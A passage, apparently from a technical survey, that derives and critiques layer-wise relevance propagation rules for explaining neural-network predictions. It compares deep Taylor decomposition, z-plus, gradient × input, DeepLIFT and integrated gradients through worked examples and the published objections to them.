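Instead of expanding the whole network at a single root point, deep Taylor decomposition starts at the output and works down one layer at a time. Suppose neuron $k$ has already received its relevance $R_k$. This relevance depends on the activations $a_i$ in the layer below, so we can treat it as a function $R_k(a)$ and look for activations $\tilde a^{(k)}$ at which it is zero. The first-order terms of the expansion at that point become the messages:

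$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_i}\bigl(\tilde a^{(k)}\bigr)\,\bigl(a_i-\tilde a_i^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Each neuron has its own root point, and the procedure repeats one layer further down.

This requires a formula for $R_k(a)$. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that relevance is the neuron's activation times a positive constant, $R_k=c_k a_k$. The assumption is partly true by construction. If the layer above used the positive-weights rule derived below, then

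$$R_k=a_k\cdot\sum_l\frac{w_{kl}^+R_l}{\sum_h a_hw_{hl}^+},$$

where $l$ runs over the neurons that $k$ feeds. The activation is an exact factor, and $c_k$ is the sum that multiplies it. But that sum contains the activations of the whole layer and the relevances above it, so it is not really constant. The argument for treating it as one is that it should change only weakly with the activations.

In the example network with $b=0$ and $x=(1,2)$, the positive-weights rule gives $h_1$ the whole output of 5. The activation of $h_1$ is 3, so $c=5/3$. Halving $x_1$ to 0.5 lowers the activation to 2.5 but leaves the output at 5, so the supposed constant $c$ rises by a fifth, to 2.

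### Deriving the positive-weights rule

The derivation starts with one neuron, $a_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i a_iw_{ik}+b_k)$, with inputs $a_i\ge 0$ and a bias $b_k\le 0$. If its output is zero, its relevance is also zero, so it has none to pass on. If its output is positive, the derivation takes three steps.

1. **Choose a line to search.** Shrink all inputs with positive weights towards zero at the same rate, and leave the others alone. At the end of this line only the negative weights and the bias remain in the sum, so the neuron is off. The line must therefore contain a root. Every point on it is also a possible set of activations, because none of the values is negative.

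2. **Find the root.** Shrinking those inputs by a fraction $t$ lowers the sum by $t\sum_h a_hw_{hk}^+$. The sum starts at $a_k$, so it reaches zero at
$$t=\frac{a_k}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}^+}.$$

3. **Multiply slope by distance.** On the active side of the kink, the slope of $R_k$ with respect to $a_i$ is $c_kw_{ik}$. An input with a positive weight has moved by $t\,a_i$ and any other input by nothing. Hence
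$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=c_k\,a_iw_{ik}^+\,\frac{a_k}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}^+}=\frac{a_iw_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}^+}\,R_k.$$

This is the *z-plus rule*. For non-negative activations, it is the same as the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. The constant is already included in $R_k$, so we don't need to compute it separately. The messages are non-negative whenever $R_k$ is, and they sum to exactly $R_k$ even when the neuron has a bias.

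Other search lines lead to other rules. The neuron $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)$ has an activation of 1 at $x=(1,2)$. With $c=1$ and inputs between 0 and 4, four choices give:

| Rule | Search line from $x$ | Root point | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | towards the origin | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| $w^2$ | to the nearest root | (0.53, 2.12) | (0.94, 0.06) |
| z-plus | shrink $x_1$ only | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) |
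| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | towards (0, 4) | (0.67, 2.67) | (0.67, 0.33) |

All four points are genuine roots and all four pairs add up to 1.

### Why many small expansions seemed safer

For one neuron, the roots form a flat surface and the formula above gives the root point directly, whereas a whole network requires a slow and unreliable search. A single neuron is exactly linear between its root and its input, so the expansion has no remainder and loses no relevance, provided $c_k$ is constant. Each expansion also uses the slope of one neuron rather than the noisy gradient of the entire network.

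In the first experiment of the deep Taylor paper, a network had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. One-step Taylor decomposition at the nearest root lost a large part of the output, while the deep version conserved it. When the network got a second hidden layer, the one-step heatmaps became noisy and incomplete, while the deep ones stayed much the same. Conservation follows from the rules, so the evidence here is how the heatmaps look. Earlier LRP settings gave sharper heatmaps, but their best parameters differed from one network to the next.

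### Does the theory select a rule?

The algebra for one neuron is undisputed, but Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object to what happens when the Taylor expansions are chained across layers.

As in the one-step version, the root must lie on the same linear piece as the input. A hidden neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that the piece on which this relevance is linear can be no larger than the corresponding piece of the network above. Working neuron by neuron therefore doesn't widen the choice of root points. It only seems to because treating $c_k$ as constant ignores how the relevance depends on the upper layers.

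The rules don't guarantee that the roots stay inside the permitted region. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for a random three-layer network, using 1,000 random inputs, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. For every rule they tried, including LRP-0, gamma and z-plus, some gradients differed, so those roots lay outside the region. Some roots even produced the same output as the original input, so the difference between the two points can't explain that output. This experiment on one small untrained network shows that the theory's condition can fail, but it does not establish how badly this distorts the heatmap of a trained classifier.

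Their other argument is about whether a root moves when the activations change slightly. If the roots stay where they are, the slopes that pass down through the layers are the ordinary derivatives of the network. With a root $\tilde x$ in the input layer, the relevances become

$$R=\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

up to whatever relevance remains at $\tilde x$. For $\tilde x=0$ this is gradient × input. The whole recursive apparatus has then produced a method that takes one line to define, and one whose noise deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid.

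If the roots do move, their derivatives enter the next expansion, and the theory hardly restricts them. For example, let two hidden neurons copy their inputs, so that $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, and let $f=h_1-h_2$. At $x=(3,1)$ the output is 2. Expanding at the hidden-layer root $(1,1)$ gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of 0.

- Suppose the root is always $(1,1)$. The relevance of $h_1$ is then $x_1-1$ as a function of the input, and all of it goes to $x_1$.
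- Suppose instead that the root is always $(h_2,h_2)$, which for this input is the same point. The relevance of $h_1$ is now $x_1-x_2$. One of its roots is $(3,3)$, and expanding there gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ the full 2.

Both decompositions conserve relevance, and every expansion stays within its linear piece. But the second assigns all the relevance to the input that lowered the output, through a neuron to which that input is not connected. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

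That conclusion is right about the general theory, but it matters less for the rules in use. They treat $c_k$ as constant, ignoring how the root moves, so each rule still gives one definite heatmap. But they lack a reason for preferring one root to another. The original paper chooses the root based on the range of the inputs, with z-plus for non-negative activations and $w^2$ for unrestricted ones, but many roots satisfy the same range constraint. Switching to smooth activation functions would not help much either, because each expansion would then involve higher-order derivatives.

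This objection applies to every rule whose justification relies on deep Taylor decomposition, including z-plus, $w^2$, $z^{\mathcal B}$ and gamma. It leaves them, like the original LRP rules, as reasonable heuristics that need testing.

### Products of non-negative matrices

A second, narrower objection concerns the heatmaps themselves. For a fixed input, passing relevance down one layer multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix, whose entries are the shares of each neuron's relevance that go to each of its inputs. Passing relevance through the whole network multiplies the vector by the product of these matrices. Under the z-plus rule, no entry is negative. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove that multiplying by a product of such matrices removes almost all information about the starting vector.

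Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the split is $(0.6,\,0.4)$ after one layer and $(0.504,\,0.496)$ after three. If it all starts on the second, the split after three layers is $(0.496,\,0.504)$, which is nearly the same. If the shares are instead 120% and $-20\%$, the two starting points give $(1.87,\,-0.87)$ and $(-0.87,\,1.87)$ after three layers, which are farther apart than at the start.

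Multiplying by a non-negative matrix keeps the result inside the cone spanned by the earlier columns, and the cone narrows with every layer. The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The product of these matrices then approaches a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by it gives $c(\gamma^\top v)$, which is the pattern $c$ at a different scale. Researchers usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference in scale.

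Real networks have finitely many layers, so how close they come to this limit has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues did this with 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one test, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen logit, using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the rules that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In their VGG-16 example, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

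Another test replaced the relevance in an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both down to the input. If the rule keeps information about the upper layers, the two results should differ. For z-plus on the six-layer network, their median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, so the results can converge even without extreme depth. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ also converged, although it has negative shares, so negative shares are evidently necessary but not sufficient to prevent convergence.

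LRP-0 did not converge. In a ReLU network without biases, it equals gradient × input, and its matrices contain positive and negative entries in the same proportions as the forward pass. Integrated gradients and other methods that use the true gradient also do not converge, for similar reasons. The rank-one result is therefore an objection to rules that discard or heavily discount negative contributions, not to LRP as a whole. It also applies to several methods outside LRP, including excitation backpropagation, which uses the z-plus rule under another name.

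DeepLIFT is the exception among the methods with modified backward passes. Like the alpha-beta rule, it separates positive from negative contributions, but it lets them cross over. A negative contribution that passes through a negative weight counts as positive in the layer below, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this crossing, the two streams ran separately, each behaved like a chain of non-negative matrices, and DeepLIFT converged too.

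### A disagreement over good heatmaps

Z-plus heatmaps have done well in tests with known answers, which is odd if they hardly depend on the class. Arras, Osman and Samek had tested them on CLEVR, a collection of generated images with questions such as what shape a certain object has, and found that the heatmaps highlighted the objects that the question was about. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

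Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and made z-plus heatmaps for 1,000 cases. The heatmaps did not visibly change when they were made for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". When Sixt and Landgraf changed the question, the heatmaps highlighted other objects.

This happens because the network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image locations before its later layers compare them. The question therefore changes the activations, which the z-plus rule uses to distribute relevance. As a result, a heatmap can mark the right object while containing almost no information about the answer. If somebody retrained the final layers to output "cube" whenever they now output "sphere", the explanation would stay the same. That may be acceptable for a user who only wants to know which part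 of the image the network used. Sixt and colleagues make a similar allowance for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local signs of the disease are informative and little in the image points to a competing class.

### Composite rules and contrastive targets

The usual reply is that z-plus should not be applied to every layer. Composites, which keep LRP-0 near the output and favour positive contributions only in the convolutional layers, produce heatmaps that change with the class.

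Sixt and colleagues regard this as a partial repair. In VGG-16, the class-specific relevance from the upper layers can brighten or darken whole regions, but the convergent rule fixes the detail within each region. Sixt and Landgraf compare the effect to scaling a finished picture on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8 cells. Composites work because a convolution mixes only nearby locations, which keeps the regions separate. The composite did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer and whose last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few small filters cover most of the image. A composite should therefore be able to show which of two separate objects supports a class, but we should be more cautious about fine details, such as whether the ear or the eye supports it.

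A second repair, contrastive LRP, changes the target by comparing the chosen class with all the others. It makes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for the other classes together, scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero. The subtraction cancels what the two maps share. But if the maps are almost identical, little is left, and displaying it at full brightness magnifies small differences. The scores also no longer decompose the logit, since they sum to zero before the negative values are removed.

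Contrastive excitation backpropagation propagates through the final layer twice, once with the original weights and once with their signs reversed, and subtracts the second result from the first. The subtraction introduces negative entries into one matrix of the chain. According to Sixt and colleagues, this makes the heatmaps more class-specific, but additional fully connected layers below would remove the difference.

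### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues first exposed some of these failures with a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original at each stage. The randomised network no longer makes sensible predictions, so an explanation of its predictions ought to change. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every ReLU, stayed the same when the last layer was randomised. They also pointed out that an edge detector, which does not use the model, can produce similar images.

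Sixt and colleagues ran the check on more methods and found the same two groups. On VGG-16, the convergent rules gave nearly unchanged heatmaps even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised, while the heatmaps from LRP-0 and DeepLIFT changed. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire z-plus heatmap, as we would expect from the rank-one result, so they also compared the inverted version.

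Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, reply that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Most of them also helped develop LRP, but their arguments don't depend on that. They begin by noting that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do worse than gradient methods under randomisation, yet clearly better when one blurs the parts of an image that each method scores highest and measures how much the prediction falls.

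Noise is part of the explanation. Structural similarity depends on how strongly two heatmaps vary together, so two unrelated patterns of random speckle score very low. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass the test easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

Randomising layers also leaves some of the network's old behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and the lake should stay irrelevant. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 after randomising everything above layer 12. They used a composite of gamma and LRP-0, so the similarity between the relevance maps before and after randomisation was not due only to the z-plus rule. Large activations also tend to dominate under random weights.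 If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, their formula gives the less active group about a 3% chance of contributing more. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past one randomised layer that the logits before and after randomisation were still strongly correlated.

Preprocessing also affects the result of the check. Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute scores, but Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes if the scores keep their signs.

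These points are good reasons not to treat a bigger change as a better score, and they apply to every heatmap method ranked this way. Binder and colleagues still accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the explanation. These points do not answer the objection raised by the random-logit test, which leaves the network intact and changes only the class being explained. A lake that is irrelevant to one class may well be irrelevant to all of them, so the heatmaps should have something in common, but it is much harder to see why the heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel should be practically the same.

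In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give a different explanation for why these heatmaps change little when weights are randomised. In a layer of many neurons, random weight vectors point in all directions, and ReLU switches off the neurons whose vectors point away from the input. If the backward pass also filters out negative terms, it adds up only vectors that lie on the input's side. Their components perpendicular to the input cancel, so the sum points roughly along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that for a wide random network with one hidden layer, the result is approximately the input image. An ordinary gradient mixes positive and negative terms, so its sum does not tend to align with the input.

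This would explain why a heatmap from an untrained network can look like a clean drawing of the photograph. The proof covers only one random layer, and for z-plus it treats the rule's separate denominators as a single overall scale, so it is at best a rough account of what happens in a trained classifier. Zheng and colleagues use the result to defend the heatmap as a picture of the input information the network used, not a score for each pixel. Accepting that defence means giving up the claim that z-plus divides a particular logit among the pixels, even though its values still add up to that logit.

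## When do direct and layer-by-layer scores agree?

In a ReLU network, LRP-0, the most basic layer-by-layer method, gives exactly the same input scores as the direct method gradient × input if each neuron's denominator includes its bias. Spreading the bias over the inputs breaks this equality, but in small networks the resulting scores can equal those of integrated gradients instead.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

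Neuron $k$ computes the sum $z_k=\sum_i a_iw_{ik}+b_k$ and outputs $a_k=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$. The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to an activation one layer below:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}=\sum_k w_{ik}\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

Now define the relevance of every neuron as its value times its gradient, $R_k=a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. Multiplying both sides by $a_i$ and substituting $R_k/a_k$ for the last derivative gives

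$$R_i=\sum_k a_iw_{ik}\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_k)}{a_k}\,R_k.$$

If neuron $k$ is active, its slope is 1 and $a_k=z_k$, so the fraction is $1/z_k$ and the formula becomes

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{z_k}\,R_k.$$

This is LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator. If neuron $k$ is inactive, its relevance is zero and it passes nothing on under either method. Both methods start with an output relevance of $f(x)$, because the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. The relevances therefore agree in every layer.

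Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016 in a slightly different way. They multiplied out the messages of two successive layers and found that the activation of the neuron in between cancels. Gradient × input therefore gives the limit of the epsilon rule as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, without any division.

The proof requires the activation function's slope to equal its output divided by its input, which holds only if every linear piece lies on a line through the origin. The result as stated, for all piecewise linear activation functions, is therefore too broad. The ReLU meets the condition, as does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat fails it, because at an input of 2 its slope is 0 but its output divided by its input is ½.

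Shrikumar and colleagues relied on this equality in the later DeepLIFT paper, where they ran gradient × input in place of LRP because they knew of no LRP software for graphics processors. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also treats the two as one method for its ReLU models.

LRP-0 also inherits the weaknesses of gradient × input, including zero scores on flat stretches of a function. For $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the hidden neuron is off, so LRP-0 gives the input a score of zero and assigns the whole score of 1 to the output neuron's bias. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this same example, but suggests that LRP avoids such zero scores by taking large steps instead of derivatives.

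The equality requires $\varepsilon=0$, and using a nonzero $\varepsilon$ can matter in practice. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) describes a training method that minimises the relevance of image backgrounds. Training converged better with the epsilon rule than with LRP-0 or gradient × input, and the resulting classifier was less easily misled by backgrounds.

### Testing a layer for conservation

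The same substitution works for any layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, not only for weighted sums and ReLUs. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write gradient × input as a propagation rule:

$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

with $0/0$ counted as zero. Adding up over the inputs shows what the layer does to the total:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\sum_j c_j\,R(y_j),\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{y_j}\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

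The layer conserves relevance if $c_j=1$ for every output. If every layer does this, the input scores add up to the logit. If the scores don't add up, we can find the layer responsible by checking the factors $c_j$.

| Layer | Factor $c$ |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum without a bias | 1 |
| ReLU or max pooling | 1 |
| Weighted sum with bias $b$ | $(y-b)/y$ |
| tanh with an input of 2 | 0.15 |
| Product of two inputs, $y=x_1x_2$ | 2 |

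A product doubles the relevance because each of its two inputs receives the full amount. In the example network with $b=-1$, the sum inside $h_1$ is 2, so the factor is $\tfrac32$, which raises a relevance of 4 to 6. Ali and colleagues applied the test to transformers and found that attention and normalisation fail it.

### One backward pass with different slopes

The proof by Ancona and colleagues that LRP is backpropagation with a modified slope covers the epsilon rule (for negligible $\varepsilon$) and also DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. For a nonlinear function $\phi$ with input $z$, where $z'$ is the value of $z$ when the network runs on the baseline, the slopes are

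- $\phi'(z)$ for gradient × input;
- $\phi(z)/z$ for LRP;
- $(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))/(z-z')$ for DeepLIFT.

The last step multiplies the result by $x_i$, or by $x_i-x'_i$ for DeepLIFT. A programmer can therefore compute LRP by overriding the activation function's derivative in a few lines of code. This approach does not extend to the alpha-beta and gamma rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently.

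Some values show when the slopes differ, with $z'=0$ for DeepLIFT. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

| Function and input | Gradient × input | LRP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $z=2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, $z=2$ | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid, $z=2$ | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Sigmoid, $z=0.01$ | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |

For tanh, LRP and DeepLIFT agree, while the ordinary derivative is almost zero. The two methods agree if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and $\phi(0)=0$, because every neuron then outputs zero on the baseline. The sigmoid doesn't meet the last condition because its output at zero is 0.5. Dividing that by a small $z$ gives a huge slope. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that such slopes concentrate the relevance on a few features.

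The slopes don't determine how to handle products, which occur in the gates of an LSTM. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whose output at $(2,1)$ is 1. With a zero baseline and the ordinary derivative for the product, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2. The error comes from this treatment of products, not from DeepLIFT in general. The 2016 version by Shrikumar and colleagues includes a rule that divides the change in a product between its two factors, which gives each input ½ here.

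### Networks without biases

Removing the biases makes integrated gradients agree too. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline whenever $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for every $\alpha\ge 0$. Under this condition, scaling the input leaves the gradient unchanged, so the average gradient along the line from zero to the input is the gradient at the input.

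In a ReLU network without biases, four methods therefore give identical scores: LRP-0, gradient × input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. This is why they all gave $(0,5)$ for the example network with $b=0$. The agreement follows from algebra, so it is not independent evidence that the scores are right.

Hesse and colleagues also cover functions that satisfy $f(\alpha x)=\alpha^kf(x)$. For these functions, integrated gradients equals the gradient × input score divided by $k$. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ has $k=2$. At $(1,1)$, gradient × input gives each feature 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the function's output. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½, so the scores add up to the output of 1.

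They propose building networks without biases, so that one gradient evaluation replaces the many that integrated gradients needs. This helps when the scores are part of training. They tried such networks in two application domains and describe the effect on accuracy as surprisingly minor.

### What to do with the biases

Most existing networks have biases, and the bias in $h_1$ is enough to make the methods give different scores. With $b=-1$ and $x=(1,2)$, the output is 3 and the hidden relevances are $(4,-1)$. The sum inside $h_1$ is $1+2-1=2$, so LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator sends 2 to $x_1$, 4 to $x_2$ and $-2$ to the bias. The inputs receive $-2$ and 1 from $h_2$, as before. The total scores are $(0,5)$ for the inputs and $-2$ for the bias.

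One option is to assign the bias its share and report only the input scores. Arras and colleagues point out that the scores then add up to the logit only if all biases are zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero as a check on LRP software. A negative bias makes the input total larger than the output. In the example, the inputs get 5, although the output is 3.

Another option is to spread the bias over the inputs. Leaving the bias out of the denominator spreads it in proportion to the contributions, so $h_1$ sends $\tfrac43$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac83$ to $x_2$. The scores become $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac{11}{3})$, the same as with DecompX. Giving each input an equal share of the bias, as Bach and colleagues did in a linear model, would give $(-1,4)$. Both pairs add up to 3.

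Spreading the bias's relevance over the inputs can produce extreme scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and $-0.99$ to a neuron with a bias of 1 and a relevance of 1.01. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 1 and $-0.99$, and the bias receives 1. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.01 and the inputs receive 101 and $-99.99$. These scores are extreme because almost all of the neuron's activation comes from the bias, but the rule divides all the relevance between two inputs that nearly cancel.

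The third option is to report the bias as a separate term. This is equivalent to adding an extra input that always equals 1 and has the bias as its weight. In a ReLU network, the result is an exact identity:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

For the example, this is $0+5-2=3$. We think this is the best default for LRP-0 because it conserves the output without an arbitrary split. But if the bias term is large, much of the score is not attributed to the input.

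DeepLIFT avoids having to choose how to handle the bias by comparing two runs of the network. As Koenen and Wright explain, the bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It still affects the scores indirectly, because it determines where each neuron switches on.

### When spreading the bias matches integrated gradients

It is no coincidence that spreading the bias gives the same scores here as integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Take any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, $f=\sum_k v_kh_k+c$, and let $s_k=\sum_i x_iw_{ik}$ be the sum inside hidden neuron $k$ before the bias. On the line from zero to $x$, the full sum is $\alpha s_k+b_k$, which changes at a constant rate. The neuron's average slope is therefore its total rise divided by the total change in the sum, and integrated gradients assigns to input $i$, through this neuron,

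$$x_iw_{ik}\int_0^1\mathrm{ReLU}'(\alpha s_k+b_k)\,d\alpha=x_iw_{ik}\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(s_k+b_k)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k)}{s_k}.$$

If $b_k\le 0$, the second ReLU is zero and the expression reduces to $(x_iw_{ik}/s_k)\,h_k$. Multiplying by the output weights and adding over the neurons gives

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{x_iw_{ik}}{s_k}\,v_kh_k.$$

Here $v_kh_k$ is the relevance of the hidden neuron, and the fraction is the share that input $i$ gets when the denominator leaves out the bias. This is the proportional spreading rule. (The output bias $c$ stays outside the sum, because integrated gradients explains $f(x)-f(0)$.)

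The condition on the hidden biases is necessary. With $b=1$, the example network outputs 7. Spreading the bias gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac{19}{3})$, but integrated gradients gives $(0,5)$, which sums to 5 rather than 7 because the output at zero is 2. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator matches integrated gradients here. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the full fraction with both ReLUs, so with one hidden layer it equals integrated gradients whatever the sign of the biases.

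The proof fails for deeper networks because the neurons of the first layer switch on at different points along the line. The sum inside a second-layer neuron therefore doesn't change at a constant rate, so its start and end values don't determine the neuron's average slope. Also, the average of a product of slopes is not generally equal to the product of their averages.

A pair of networks from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows the effect:

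$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\bigr),\qquad q=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

At $(3,1)$ both output 1. Along the line from zero in network $q$, the sum inside the last neuron first falls from 0 to $-\tfrac13$, because $x_1$ has not yet reached its threshold, and then rises to 1. The last neuron is on for only half of the line, so integrated gradients gives $(1.5,-0.5)$. Rescale uses only the sum's values at the two ends of the line, 0 and 1, so it treats the last neuron as if it were on throughout and gives $(2,-1)$. Spreading the bias also gives $(2,-1)$. Even so, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well and ran faster on most of the networks they tested, apart from those with multiplicative gates.

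### Implementation invariance

Networks $p$ and $q$ compute the same function for all inputs. If $x_1$ is below 1, both output zero, and otherwise subtracting 1 before or after the inner ReLU makes no difference. But some methods give them different scores at $(3,1)$:

| Method | Network $p$ | Network $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP-0, bias reported separately | (3, −1), bias −1 | (3, −1), bias −1 |
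| LRP-0, bias spread in proportion | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) from zero | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

A method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it always gives the same scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a basic requirement. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, which does not involve the network's internals. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to change with those weights.

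They list LRP among the methods that fail on this pair. The version that spreads the bias does fail, but LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator passes. It must pass in any ReLU network because it equals gradient × input there.

The z-plus rule fails much more badly. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ outputs 1 at $(1,1)$. Suppose we add two hidden neurons that both copy $x_2$, with output weights of 99 and $-99$. Their contributions cancel, so the output is still 1 and does not depend on $x_2$. But z-plus ignores the negative contribution, so it gives $x_2$ 99% of the relevance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports a similar construction in VGG19, an image classifier. The network's input was a grid of images, and each output was connected to only one cell of the grid. Adding a layer with two extra neurons left the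 function unchanged but moved almost all of the z-plus relevance to cells that could not affect the output.

One reply to Sundararajan and colleagues is that an explanation of a mechanism should depend on the mechanism. Sarpong and Commey characterise LRP and DeepLIFT by how they distribute a quantity through the network's computation graph, so both methods depend on that graph by design. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues aim to explain input-output behaviour, and they acknowledge in the conclusion that they have not addressed the logic the network uses.

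The reply is somewhat persuasive for $p$ and $q$. Network $q$ applies its threshold to $x_1$ alone, so the spreading rule assigns the whole bias to $x_1$, lowering its score from 3 to 2. Network $p$ applies the threshold after combining the inputs, and the rule halves both scores. This difference may help an engineer who wants to modify the network, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why a model set a certain insurance premium, since both networks would produce the same premium in every case.

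However, a method can describe the mechanism without changing the input scores. LRP-0 gives the first-layer neurons relevances of $(3,-1)$ in $p$ and $(2,-1)$ in $q$, but assigns the inputs $(3,-1)$ in both. The reply does not justify z-plus either, because both added neurons are part of the mechanism, and z-plus includes the one that raises the output but omits the one that cancels it.

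## Does conservation make a decomposition correct?

Conservation does not make a decomposition correct. The z-plus rule conserved the output even when it assigned 99% of the relevance to an input with no effect. Researchers therefore impose further conditions, and a full set of them can leave only one possible decomposition. Even that decomposition does not answer some natural questions about the model.

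### One equation for many scores

An input with $n$ features has $n$ unknown scores, and conservation is a single equation, so $n-1$ scores remain free. One could draw all but the last at random and then set the last so that the total is correct. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so conservation would allow 150,527 random scores.

The example network with $b=-1$ has an output of 3, which the methods so far have split into $(0,3)$, $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac{11}{3})$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac72)$ and $(-1,4)$. REAT and its naive version also split the same logit differently. Layer-wise conservation does not determine a unique split, because each layer adds an equation but also a new set of unknown scores.

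The absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues give as a bad example shows how far wrong a conserving rule can go. For a linear model with terms $c_1,\dots,c_n$, it is

$$R_i=\frac{|c_i|}{\sum_j|c_j|}\,f(x).$$

If the terms are 5 and $-4$, the output is 1 and the scores are $(\tfrac59,\tfrac49)$. If the second term changes to $-6$, the output is $-1$ and the scores become $(-\tfrac5{11},-\tfrac6{11})$. The first feature now appears to count against the class, although its term is still 5.

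Bach and colleagues want positive scores to mean evidence for the class and negative scores to mean evidence against it, which would exclude such results. Their ordering constraint alone would not exclude them, because its formal version compares only inputs with positive contributions, and the absolute-value rule ranks those correctly. But their formal definition of LRP omits the sign requirement, so the absolute-value rule technically counts as LRP.

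### Axioms that single out one answer

Other authors state their conditions as axioms about the function:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the function gets a score of zero. |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. |
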